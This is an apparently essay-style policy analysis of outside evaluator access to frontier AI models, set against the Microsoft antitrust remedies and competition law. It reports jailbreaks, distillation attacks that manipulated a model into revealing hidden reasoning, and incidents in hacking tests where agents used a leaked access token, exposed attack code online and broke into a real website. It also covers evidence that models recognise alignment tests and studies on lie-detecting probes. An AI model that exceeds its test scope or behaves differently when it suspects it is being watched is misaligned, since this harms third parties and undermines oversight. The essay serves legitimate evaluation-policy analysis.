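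Suppose an outside monitor works by reading a coding agent's written reasoning. The agent's developer would be acting as Microsoft did toward WordPerfect if it encouraged this for a year, then started sending customers only a short summary while its own monitor continued to read the full text. The outside monitor would still run, as WordPerfect did on Windows 95, but it would miss things that the developer's product caught. Removing token probabilities could do similar damage to a tool that used them to estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer. The developer might have a decent reason for either change, since competitors can use reasoning text and probabilities to copy a model.

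Developers control these interfaces, so they could do this. Safety tool makers therefore have reason to worry, and perhaps to avoid depending on data from a single developer, but this isn't evidence that anyone has suffered. The lack of a known victim is only mildly reassuring, because the market is young and a start-up whose product stops working after an API change may fix it quietly rather than tell its customers.

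### Researchers without an invitation

Uninvited researchers had weak protection from the start. In July 2023, several AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* later reviewed seven leading developers and found that none fully protected independent research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by members of the *Safe Harbor* team, says companies' terms did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (trick them into ignoring their safety rules), even to look for threats to national security.

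That review describes the rules as of 2024, and some companies have since changed their practices. But a similar problem arose in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. A security researcher known as @log4j had been using OpenAI's models to study the software in a 2025 Samsung television. On October 23 the researcher reported that OpenAI had closed the account for "Cyber Abuse", with about $500 of credit in it. Three days later, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that such blocks were mostly accidents, because the line was hard to draw, and that the company had never banned reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works). On November 3 OpenAI restored the account, admitted closing it "incorrectly" and apologized.

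The researcher was using the model, not testing it, so this was not a ban for AI safety research. The researcher lost the account two days after publishing the work on the television, but if the findings embarrassed anyone, it was Samsung. OpenAI's stated reason and its apology both suggest that a misuse detector mistook legitimate security work for an attack. If so, the case is slight evidence against the idea that developers mainly close the accounts of people whose findings embarrass them. A researcher probing a model for dangerous answers would look even more like an attacker, and could lose an account without anyone at the company having read the findings.

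Eleven days is a fairly quick correction, but @log4j was well known and the ban had caused an outcry online. A graduate student with no followers might wait much longer. OpenAI's email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy, so the next researcher can rely on little more than roon's assurance on social media.

### Bounties and approval schemes

Developers are more generous when they choose what outsiders look for. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, offering outsiders rewards for finding flaws. The main target was a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, participants found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Differences between the two tests may explain the different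 results, but the institute's progress is a reason not to treat the bounty result as proof that the safeguards hold.

A bounty directs researchers to the flaws the company already worries about. For example, someone studying whether Claude gives worse medical advice to poor people gets nothing from a jailbreak bounty, and the bounty's rules may not protect that person's account.

Anthropic also lets some users work without certain safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but lacks some of its restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of companies that defend important software and networks, and planned a scheme for other cybersecurity organizations to apply for access. It planned to start a similar scheme for biology with a small number of researchers from life science organizations. For everyone else, Fable passed most biology and chemistry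 requests to an older model, and Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

These schemes are for people who want to use the model for defence or medicine. They can help with testing indirectly, because an approved user sees more of what the model can do. But Anthropic designed them for organizations, so a hobbyist working at home would have trouble getting in. Approval also turns an uninvited researcher into an invited one, whose access the company can later withdraw.

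Even ordinary users of Anthropic's most capable models have limited privacy. In June the company began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect new attacks. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes an exception for eligible businesses, but a lone researcher who finds a new jailbreak should assume that Anthropic may learn of it before publication. That helps Anthropic fix the flaw early, but it also removes one of the few advantages these researchers had over invited evaluators, which was that the developer didn't know what they were working on.

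Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that restrictions at Anthropic and OpenAI were driving some security researchers to open models, including Chinese ones, that they could run on their own machines. Switching works for someone who needs a model's help studying a television, but not for a researcher who wants to know whether Claude or ChatGPT is safe. It also leaves fewer skilled outsiders using those models and noticing when something is wrong.

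## Are the developers' reasons for limiting access sound?

AI developers give six main reasons for limiting what outsiders can see: theft of the model, loss of trade secrets, copying, users' privacy, dangerous information and the staff time required. All six are real problems. But most known thefts and leaks involved employees, contractors or people posing as ordinary customers, and developers can reduce most of the risks without turning evaluators away.

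### Theft of the model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safety training, and the developer can't take the copy back.

At least one such leak came from outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this as an example of accidental exposure. The leak is a strong argument against sending evaluators the weights, but a much weaker one against letting them study a model on the developer's own computers.

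*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators can run any test on a model's internals but can't copy those internals. Tlaie and Farrell thought on-site work was the safest way to do this, though legal and political obstacles made it unfeasible at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work in their offices, so the obstacles were smaller than they looked, at least for voluntary visits. Remote work is harder to secure. One option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. In March 2025 nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of parameters.

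### Trade secrets

An evaluator who learns how a company trained its model could take that knowledge to a competitor, and fear of this helped cause the dispute over publication. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the hardware and software in its AI data centres. Hurel and her colleagues give no example of an evaluator doing the same, but few evaluators have had access to such secrets, so the lack of examples is only mildly reassuring.

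Developers can make evaluators sign contracts that forbid them to use what they learn, and can check reports for secrets before publication. They can also share less. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Sharing the minimum works well when an evaluator has a fixed set of questions, but badly when the evaluator is looking for an unknown flaw, such as the gap in Anthropic's monitoring that METR discovered, because neither side can say in advance which information will reveal it.

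### Copying a model through its outputs

A company can copy much of a model's ability without seeing its weights. It asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows how the model reached each answer.

The evidence for this danger is better than for any of the others. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, which began in early July, to extract reasoning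 that the company hides from users. The operators manipulated the model into revealing it.

The agencies say these companies gained access through APIs, cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions. They do not mention evaluators, so shutting evaluators out would not have helped stop the campaigns. The threat is a good reason to hide raw reasoning from the public, but not from METR. OpenAI seems to agree, since its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in their evaluations since GPT-5.

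Developers can also make the reasoning harder to extract without cutting off anyone's access. In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks of this kind succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra but 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

Other defences could harm uninvited researchers. The US agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A student running thousands of safety tests from a new account would look much the same. The altered answers would spoil the student's results without warning, as the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 could have done. Openly blocking the account would be better for research, though it would also alert a real copier, who could then try another method.

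### Users' privacy

An evaluator who checks whether a company's monitors work may need to read what customers typed. Training data can contain personal information too, and researchers have recovered some of GPT-2's training data from the model itself. Hackers might also steal an evaluator's login. In August 2025 Google reported that hackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce systems, and used them to take large volumes of customer data.

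Most safety tests need no customer data. If an evaluator wants to know how often a monitor missed a dangerous request, the developer can supply the totals and some examples with the names removed. It can let the evaluator search the records without taking a copy. It can also add small random errors to published statistics so that nobody can work out one person's data from them, a method called differential privacy. Removing names doesn't always hide who someone is, because people sometimes identify themselves in what they write. But customer privacy is no reason to withhold transcripts of a developer's internal tests if no customer took part in them.

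### Dangerous information and dangerous tests

A published jailbreak can help criminals, and a detailed description of a safety filter can show them how to avoid it. Security researchers usually deal with this by telling the company first and publishing once it has had time to fix the flaw.

The tests themselves can also do harm. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents from that summer. The UK AI Security Institute had asked AI agents to break into a simulated network. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and put a server containing attack code on the open internet. The server didn't work. Three days after the test began, the institute detected the activity and contained it within about an hour. OpenAI's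 model accounted for two of the 19 events the institute identified.

The other incident happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but it had set up the test incorrectly, so they did have access. The invented target of one exercise shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site.

These incidents justify stricter rules for hacking tests. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky evaluations, decides whether to allow internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets rules for isolation, passwords, monitoring and stopping a test. It did not list any finished changes or say it would withdraw anyone's access.

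The changes OpenAI made that month were to its own research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was tightening their isolation, network access and permissions, and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during one of OpenAI's own tests. Developers and evaluators were making similar mistakes, so keeping evaluators out would not have solved the problem.

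### Staff time

Engineers have to set up evaluators' access and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. The Frontier Model Forum adds that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of computing power and that qualified assessors are scarce. Thorough testing can be expensive. When the UK AI Security Institute raised a model's budget on its hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

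A developer therefore can't host everyone who asks. It can reasonably limit the number of evaluators, or build one secure test system for all of them. But limited staff time doesn't justify restricting what evaluators publish, since reviewing and cutting their reports takes more staff time.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and her colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. They held three workshops and consulted 39 experts, some from AI developers. The table gives some of their ratings. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly.

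| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Getting past safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading the output | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

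They judged changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, partly because someone could plant a backdoor. But that danger mostly depends on the altered model reaching users. A developer can give the evaluator a separate copy on an isolated machine and delete that copy afterwards.

The "high" rating for asking questions gives a developer little reason to refuse an evaluator that access, because every paying customer already has it. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported their project, which might have inclined them towards caution, but they conclude that the risks call for protections suited to each test, "not a blanket restriction".

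### How much access does a test need?

Access is not worth even a small risk if it doesn't improve the test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much three kinds of audit gained from deeper access, more data and more computing power. For each audit, they trained a "probe", a small neural network that examines another model and outputs a verdict.

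The researchers first gave the probes only the model's answer. They then gave them the model's scores or word probabilities, and after that its hidden layers, which process information between the input and the output, beginning with the layer nearest the output. They also varied the size of each probe and the number of queries it could learn from, and ran each combination 64 times.

| Audit | Models examined | Queries | Parameters in the probe | What helped most |
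|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Deeper access |
| Lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 conversations per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to the layer nearest the output |

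The fairness audit estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a model approves 60% of loans for one group and 45% for another, the gap is 0.15. A larger probe cut the average error in estimating this gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from deeper access makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

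In the manipulation audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. The researchers measured the probe by how often it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the answers, the probe got about 0.5, however many queries it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. That last layer probably helped because it still held information about which query the model had actually received. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69.

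For lies, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, a probe trained on 100 conversations scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for a probe trained on 3,000 conversations without hidden layers. Using the layer and all 3,000 conversations raised the score to 0.98. The benefit varied between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral, which kept gaining from deeper layers, but only 0.08 for Gemma.

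A developer worried about theft might therefore share one layer's activations instead of the whole model and still give a lie detector most of what it needs. But these probes were trained on models told to lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Deeper access sometimes worsened results on new kinds of lies, perhaps because the probes fit the training examples too closely.

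The fairness and manipulation results need even more caution, because those classifiers took only five numbers as input and had three hidden layers. A result about the layer nearest the input of such a small network may not apply to a frontier model that reads whole documents. The lie detection test used much larger models, but it covered only one task and relied on a ready-made set of labelled lies, which an auditor of a new model may not have. "Computing power" here also meant the size of the probe, not the model time an evaluator such as METR needs.

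### Apollo's case for white-box access

In May 2026, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, argued that evaluators need deeper access mainly because models are getting better at recognizing tests. They asked for access to raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with weaker safeguards. They also wanted evaluators to be able to weaken a model's internal representation of being tested, as Anthropic had done in its own experiments, and see whether the model then behaves worse.

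Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows what an evaluator can learn by reading a model's reasoning. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these cases its reasoning contained moderate or strong signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested. The comparison cases contained no such signs. A black-box tester, who sees only the model's answers, would have missed this difference.

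Goyal and colleagues support Apollo's view that a model's internals can reveal lies that aren't apparent from its text. But their results on new kinds of lies are a reason not to rely on one detector, and they did not test Apollo's more ambitious idea of changing a model's activations to see how it behaves. Neither paper shows that every evaluator needs access to every layer.

Apollo's most useful proposal is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own safety team needed to reach its conclusions, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This avoids an argument about how much access is enough in general. The developer would still have to deal with the risk of letting in more people, for which Apollo suggests isolated test environments.

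### Telling a sound reason from a pretext

A real danger can still serve as a pretext, as Microsoft's crash-risk defence probably did in 1994. Four questions help to tell the difference:

- Do the limits follow the risk or the criticism?
- Do they bind the developer's commercial partners too?
- Does the developer offer a safer substitute?
- Did it withdraw access after a bad finding?

OpenAI had a sound reason for only some of its limits on the Hugging Face investigation. The main model had just led an attack on another company, so OpenAI had a security reason to stop outsiders from querying it. But OpenAI could already redact confidential details, so keeping its own handling of the incident out of the investigation mainly protected it from criticism. Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment look more like a response to risk, because METR could still publish its main conclusions.

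The question about partners is harder to answer because commercial contracts are usually private. Developers share sensitive material when it suits their business. Hurel and colleagues mention a contractor that left a folder open to the public, containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Anthropic also gave selected companies Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions than Fable 5. If Anthropic refused that version to an evaluator with equally good security, saying the model was too dangerous to share, the reason would be hard to believe. None of the cases described so far involves such a refusal. Microsoft failed this test in 1994, when its own Marvel program kept using the interfaces it had told outsiders to abandon.

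OpenAI does well at finding substitutes for full access when it hides raw reasoning from the public but shows it to METR and Apollo. It does badly with Transluce, which can't publish results about internal-only models, even though delaying publication or redacting a few details could protect most secrets. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff could have run the investigators' queries for them on an isolated system.

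Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have withdrawn an evaluator's access after a bad finding. Anthropic gave METR more access after METR criticized its February risk report, and OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back after their draft said the data was incomplete. OpenAI also brought in four embedded assessors in November, though it could have used the August incidents as an excuse to keep evaluators out. This record is encouraging, but a developer has less need to punish harsh reports if evaluators such as METR already write with future invitations in mind.

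## Did forcing Microsoft to open its interfaces work, and would it work here?

A developer with a poor reason for refusing access may keep refusing until someone forces it to stop. American and European authorities eventually forced Microsoft to share technical information with its competitors. Microsoft produced usable documentation, but years late, and its share of the server market kept growing. AI evaluators would find it hard to get a similar order, because competition law protects competition and most evaluators don't compete with AI developers.

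### The American order

After the D.C. Circuit ruled against it in 2001, Microsoft settled with the federal government and some of the states that had sued. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) turned the settlement into a court order that would last five years. Two of its rules concerned technical information:

- Microsoft had to publish the Windows interfaces that its own middleware used. The order counted Internet Explorer, Windows Media Player and Outlook Express as middleware.
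- It had to license certain communications protocols on terms that were reasonable and did not discriminate between companies. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. These ones let Windows PCs work with Microsoft's servers, the computers that store an office's files and control who may open them.

The order tied the deadline for publishing the interfaces to Microsoft's own schedule. For a new version of Windows, Microsoft had to publish them when it first offered a beta to its developer subscribers or distributed 150,000 beta copies.

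These rules would probably not have saved the namespace extensions. Word and Excel were not on the list of middleware. Marvel, Microsoft's program for connecting people to an online service, kept using the extensions but doesn't obviously fit the list either.

The order let Microsoft withhold information, such as keys and authorization tokens, that would compromise the security of particular antivirus, encryption, copy-protection or login systems. Before licensing security-related interfaces, Microsoft could also require that a company have a reasonable business need, a viable business and no history of software piracy. Those conditions made sense for software companies, but in an AI access scheme they would shut out most uninvited researchers, who don't run businesses.

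### A monitor on Microsoft's campus

The order also created a Technical Committee of three software experts. Microsoft picked one, the governments picked another, and those two picked the third. Microsoft paid them and gave them a permanent office at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. They could interview staff, copy documents, read Windows source code and use the same systems as Microsoft's employees. This was close to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised AI evaluators 24 years later.

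The committee's independence rules barred anyone who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year. Members could do no other work for either until two years after they left the committee. Apollo, which evaluates AI developers and wants to sell them its monitor, would have trouble meeting rules like these.

Outside companies could complain to the committee, which could keep their names secret. The order also barred Microsoft from retaliating against software companies for supporting rival products or using their rights under the settlement. Novell had said it kept quiet in 1994 partly because it depended on Microsoft's cooperation, so these protections dealt with a real problem.

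But the committee could say nothing in public. It reported in confidence to the governments every six months, and nobody could use its findings as evidence in court. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR can publish its main conclusions, but it has no government behind it that can act on the evidence Anthropic redacts.

### Eight years of documentation

Microsoft delivered 5,000 pages of documentation on the protocols in August 2002. The committee's engineers tested the documentation by trying to write working software from it. They reported anything missing or wrong for Microsoft to fix.

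The fixes were often poor. In early 2006 the committee checked Microsoft's proposed fixes for 58 important faults and found that only five fully solved the problem, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006). Microsoft then stopped repairing the documents one fault at a time and put senior vice-president Robert Muglia in charge of rewriting much of them. In 1994 Muglia had called Gates's decision to withdraw the namespace extensions "very good news". Microsoft also agreed to extend the protocol rules by two years and to charge no royalties until the documentation was substantially complete.

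In January 2008 the judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, extended nearly all the other rules as well. According to Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, she found that Microsoft had cooperated well with the governments but was solely to blame for documents that were five years late. Microsoft had ten people working at least partly on compliance in July 2003 and 630 by January 2008, which suggests that it badly underestimated the job at first. The job was difficult partly because nobody had ever formally documented these protocols, even inside Microsoft.

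In December 2010, just before its deadline for reporting new faults in the documents, the committee found so many that 6,018 were open at the end of the month. Microsoft and the committee had dealt with nearly all of them by the following April, partly because the committee took over some of the writing. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011) concluded that the documents were finally good enough, and the order expired on May 12, 2011.

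Page and Childers think the court asked for something close to perfection, because a committee that tests every protocol will keep finding faults, including in functions that few customers want. They would have judged Microsoft by how well it met the needs of real developers. The large number of faults found in December 2010 gives them some support, since the count clearly depended on how hard the committee looked. But developers who gave up because of bad documentation probably would not have complained, so a test based on the developers who remained could have made Microsoft's work look better than it was.

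They also object that the protocol rule had little to do with anything Microsoft had done wrong. The D.C. Circuit had condemned the company's treatment of browsers and Java, not a refusal to share protocols. The governments added the rule because they expected software to move onto networks. They were right, but acting on that prediction meant the court was ordering a product before anyone knew how many companies wanted it.

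### The European order

Sun Microsystems, which made servers, asked Microsoft for the information it needed to make them work properly with Windows networks, and Microsoft refused. In March 2004 the European Commission found that the refusal itself was an abuse of Microsoft's dominant position and fined the company €497 million. The Commission's official summary, *Commission Decision of 24 May 2004* (2007), which has the wrong month in its title, notes that Microsoft had shared similar information about earlier products, so the refusal ended an existing supply.

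The Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors complete and accurate specifications of the protocols, but not the source code, within 120 days. Microsoft could charge a reasonable price, but not one that reflected the "strategic value" of its power over PCs. For later versions, it had to release the specifications once its own product was working and reasonably stable.

Microsoft appealed and lost on this point. The Court of First Instance (2007) set three conditions for treating a refusal to license intellectual property as an abuse:

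1. The product or service is indispensable for competing in a neighbouring market.
2. The refusal would exclude any effective competition there.
3. It would prevent a new product that customers might want.

Even then, the company can defend itself by showing an objective justification. None of this requires proof that the dominant company sacrificed profit. Novell lost in the Tenth Circuit because it lacked such proof.

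Microsoft did win on one important point. The Commission had required it to accept and pay for a monitoring trustee, who could examine its documents, premises and source code independently of the Commission. The court held that EU law gave the Commission no authority to create such a post, and it criticized the lack of a time limit. The American committee had similar powers, but Microsoft had agreed to it in a settlement.

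Meanwhile Microsoft was missing its deadlines. In November 2005 the Commission threatened a daily penalty, and the European Commission's *Commission imposes penalty payment of €280.5 million on Microsoft* (2006) explains how it set the amount. It charged €1.5 million a day for incomplete documentation from December 16, 2005 to June 20, 2006:

187 days × €1.5 million = €280.5 million

Microsoft received a second penalty, of €899 million, for charging competitors too much until October 22, 2007. The General Court, which had heard Microsoft's appeal under an earlier name, later reduced this penalty to €860 million (Agence Europe, *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced*, 2012). The original fine and the two penalties came to about €1.64 billion.

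| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Settlement after a court ruling | Regulator's decision, upheld by a court |
| Information covered | Interfaces used by Microsoft's middleware; PC-to-server protocols | Protocols for office servers |
| Documentation due | February 2003 at the latest | July 2004 |
| Monitor | Committee based at Microsoft | Trustee, until the court annulled the independent powers |
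| Consequence of delay | Longer order, no royalties | Penalties of €280.5 million and €860 million |

The daily penalty didn't work quickly. Microsoft's documentation was still incomplete after 187 days, and the company agreed to acceptable prices only in October 2007, a month after losing in court. While the appeal was open, Microsoft had some hope of never having to comply.

### What happened to competition

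The best evidence about the European order's effect comes from Gore and van Rooijen (2021), *Ex Post Assessment of European Competition Policy*, a conference draft by an economic consultant and a competition lawyer. They found no clear sign that the order weakened Microsoft. Windows accounted for about 60% of revenue from low-cost servers in 2002, 68% in 2009 and 72% in 2019. Linux, the main free alternative, rose from 10% in 2002 to 22% in 2009, but was at 14% in 2019. The 2019 figures come from a different source, so Linux's later decline may partly reflect a difference in counting.

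By 2008 no company had taken a European licence to build a competing operating system for office servers. Two companies that had wanted one, Sun and Novell, were no longer pursuing the European case because they had settled with Microsoft. Novell's $536 million settlement came in the same month that it sued Microsoft over WordPerfect.

The clearest success was Samba, a free program that lets other computers act as servers for Windows PCs. In December 2007 a nonprofit paid Microsoft €10,000 for the documentation on behalf of Samba's programmers. Five years later the programmers released the first free software compatible with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users on a network, and thanked Microsoft for the documentation and for its engineers' help with testing. Microsoft also put its protocol documents online for free in February 2008, and by 2012 it knew of about 90 commercial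 products that used the protocols.

None of this shows how the market would have developed without the orders. Windows might have gained share even faster, or customers may have preferred it. Economides and Lianos also found only limited entry by competitors into the server market. They describe another part of the European remedy, a version of Windows without Media Player, as a commercial failure.

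American officials were more positive. In *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), the US Department of Justice credited the order with helping browsers, cloud computing and mobile devices to develop, and called the Technical Committee "invaluable". But the department was judging its own work, and smartphones would surely have been developed without a court order about Windows. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee thought the American remedies struck a reasonable balance, but Schmalensee had testified for Microsoft at the trial.

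The orders got Microsoft to document its interfaces but did little visible good for competition. For AI safety, the first result may matter more. Sun needed customers as well as the documents, while an evaluator with good access to a model can do useful work without winning market share.

All of this came too late for WordPerfect, which Novell had sold in March 1996, more than six years before the American order and eight years before the European one. Better documentation about servers would not have helped sell a word processor anyway.

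### Could an outsider sue an AI developer?

In the United States, a plaintiff suing over refused access would first have to prove that the developer has a monopoly or is close to getting one, and would probably fail. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another, and American courts seldom find that a company with less than half of its market has a monopoly.

A safety tool maker could try to define the market more narrowly. In 1992 the Supreme Court let independent repair companies take Kodak to trial for restricting their supply of parts for its photocopiers. Kodak had plenty of competitors in photocopiers, but a customer who already owned a Kodak machine needed Kodak parts. A business that has built its work around one developer's coding agent might be similarly stuck. If the developer shut out other companies' monitors, their makers could argue that the developer controlled the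 market for monitoring that agent. They would have to prove that changing agents was expensive enough to keep customers from leaving, and that customers hadn't known about the restriction when they chose the agent.

This argument is much weaker for evaluators. Only OpenAI can let METR inside OpenAI, but a court is unlikely to call that a monopoly, because every company is the sole supplier of access to its own offices.

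The person suing must also have suffered the right kind of harm. American law lets people claim damages for injury to their "business or property", and courts usually want the claimant to be a customer or competitor in the affected market. The three groups of outsiders would fare differently:

- A company that sells AI testing software competes with OpenAI, which owns Promptfoo. It has the best chance.
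- METR gives its findings away, so a refusal costs it no sales. It could claim that the public had lost a safety check, but antitrust law doesn't compensate for that.
- An uninvited researcher is a paying customer. Closing one account may be unfair, but it hardly affects competition between AI developers.

Even the software company would then face the profit-sacrifice test, which favours a developer with a competing product of its own.

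### Would Europe be easier?

European law has become more favourable to outsiders since the Microsoft case. The *Android Auto* ruling of February 2025 concerned an app from the energy company Enel that helped drivers find and book charging points for electric cars. Google had refused to make it work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. The app could survive without Android Auto, so access was not indispensable. The EU's Court of Justice held that refusing could still be an abuse, because Google had opened the platform to other companies' apps and access would have made Enel's app more attractive.

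Google had also said that it had no template for apps of this kind, but the court did not accept that as enough. Google had to build one within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate price for it, unless access would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible.

An AI tool maker could use *Android Auto* against a dominant developer that lets outside monitors connect to its coding agent but gives them no way to see when the agent starts a copy of itself. Under that ruling, the lack of an interface would be a poor excuse. The developer could still object that the information would help people attack the agent, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was true.

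But the ruling applies only to dominant companies, so competition between AI developers is an obstacle in Europe too. It also concerned an app that people might want to use in their cars. An evaluator who wants to read a model's training records isn't offering the developer's customers an app, so the ruling is little guide to how such a request would be treated.

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of these difficulties. It imposes duties on very large companies that the European Commission has named as "gatekeepers", so nobody has to prove an abuse first. As passed in 2022, it covers services such as operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. It does not list AI models as a separate category, though a chatbot might count as a virtual assistant.

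The Commission has already applied the act to AI through operating systems. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that its own Gemini assistant uses. That access could help a company whose assistant competes with Gemini, and perhaps a safety app that needs the same features, but it would not let anyone inspect Gemini's internal workings. The act's interoperability rules cover connections between products, whereas METR and Transluce mostly ask for information about how a product behaves and how its maker supervises it.

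### When developers agree with each other

Competition law could also hinder safety access. If each developer sets its own terms for evaluators, the evaluators have to negotiate the same points repeatedly, and a developer may fear that generous terms will put it at a disadvantage. Common terms would solve both problems, but competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk being accused of collusion. A collusion case, unlike a claim about one company's refusal, doesn't require anyone to have a monopoly.

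On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could talk about safety, but Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

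Public statements by several chief executives in favour of the same policy are weak evidence of an agreement, and US law gives companies considerable freedom to campaign together for new laws. But the suit shows why lawyers may advise a developer to avoid even harmless discussions. A slowdown would deprive subscribers of better products, at least for a time, whereas a shared rule about how evaluators handle trade secrets would do them very little harm. The table is a rough guide to how the legal risk might vary.

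| What developers agree | Possible complaint | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| To offer evaluators the same minimum access | Few, since each can offer more | Low |
| To use only evaluators on a shared list | Those left off could call it a boycott | Lower if the criteria are open and fair |
| To stop evaluators at one company from working at another | It limits competition for their services | Fairly high |
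| To cap what they pay evaluators | Buyers are fixing a price | High |
| To hold back every model until outside tests are finished | Customers wait longer for new products | Fairly high without a law that requires it |

The third row matters because Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each discussed such a restriction in their talks with evaluators. A company that imposes it alone is protecting its secrets, but if the two agreed on it, they would be limiting whom a small number of specialists could work for.

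Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November 2026 opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust*. The Chamber represents businesses, but the experts' answer seems right for evaluator access. An exemption broad enough to cover every safety discussion could also protect agreements to delay a competitor's product or keep prices up. Regulators could instead issue guidance stating that minimum access terms are acceptable and that agreements on fees or release dates need separate approval.

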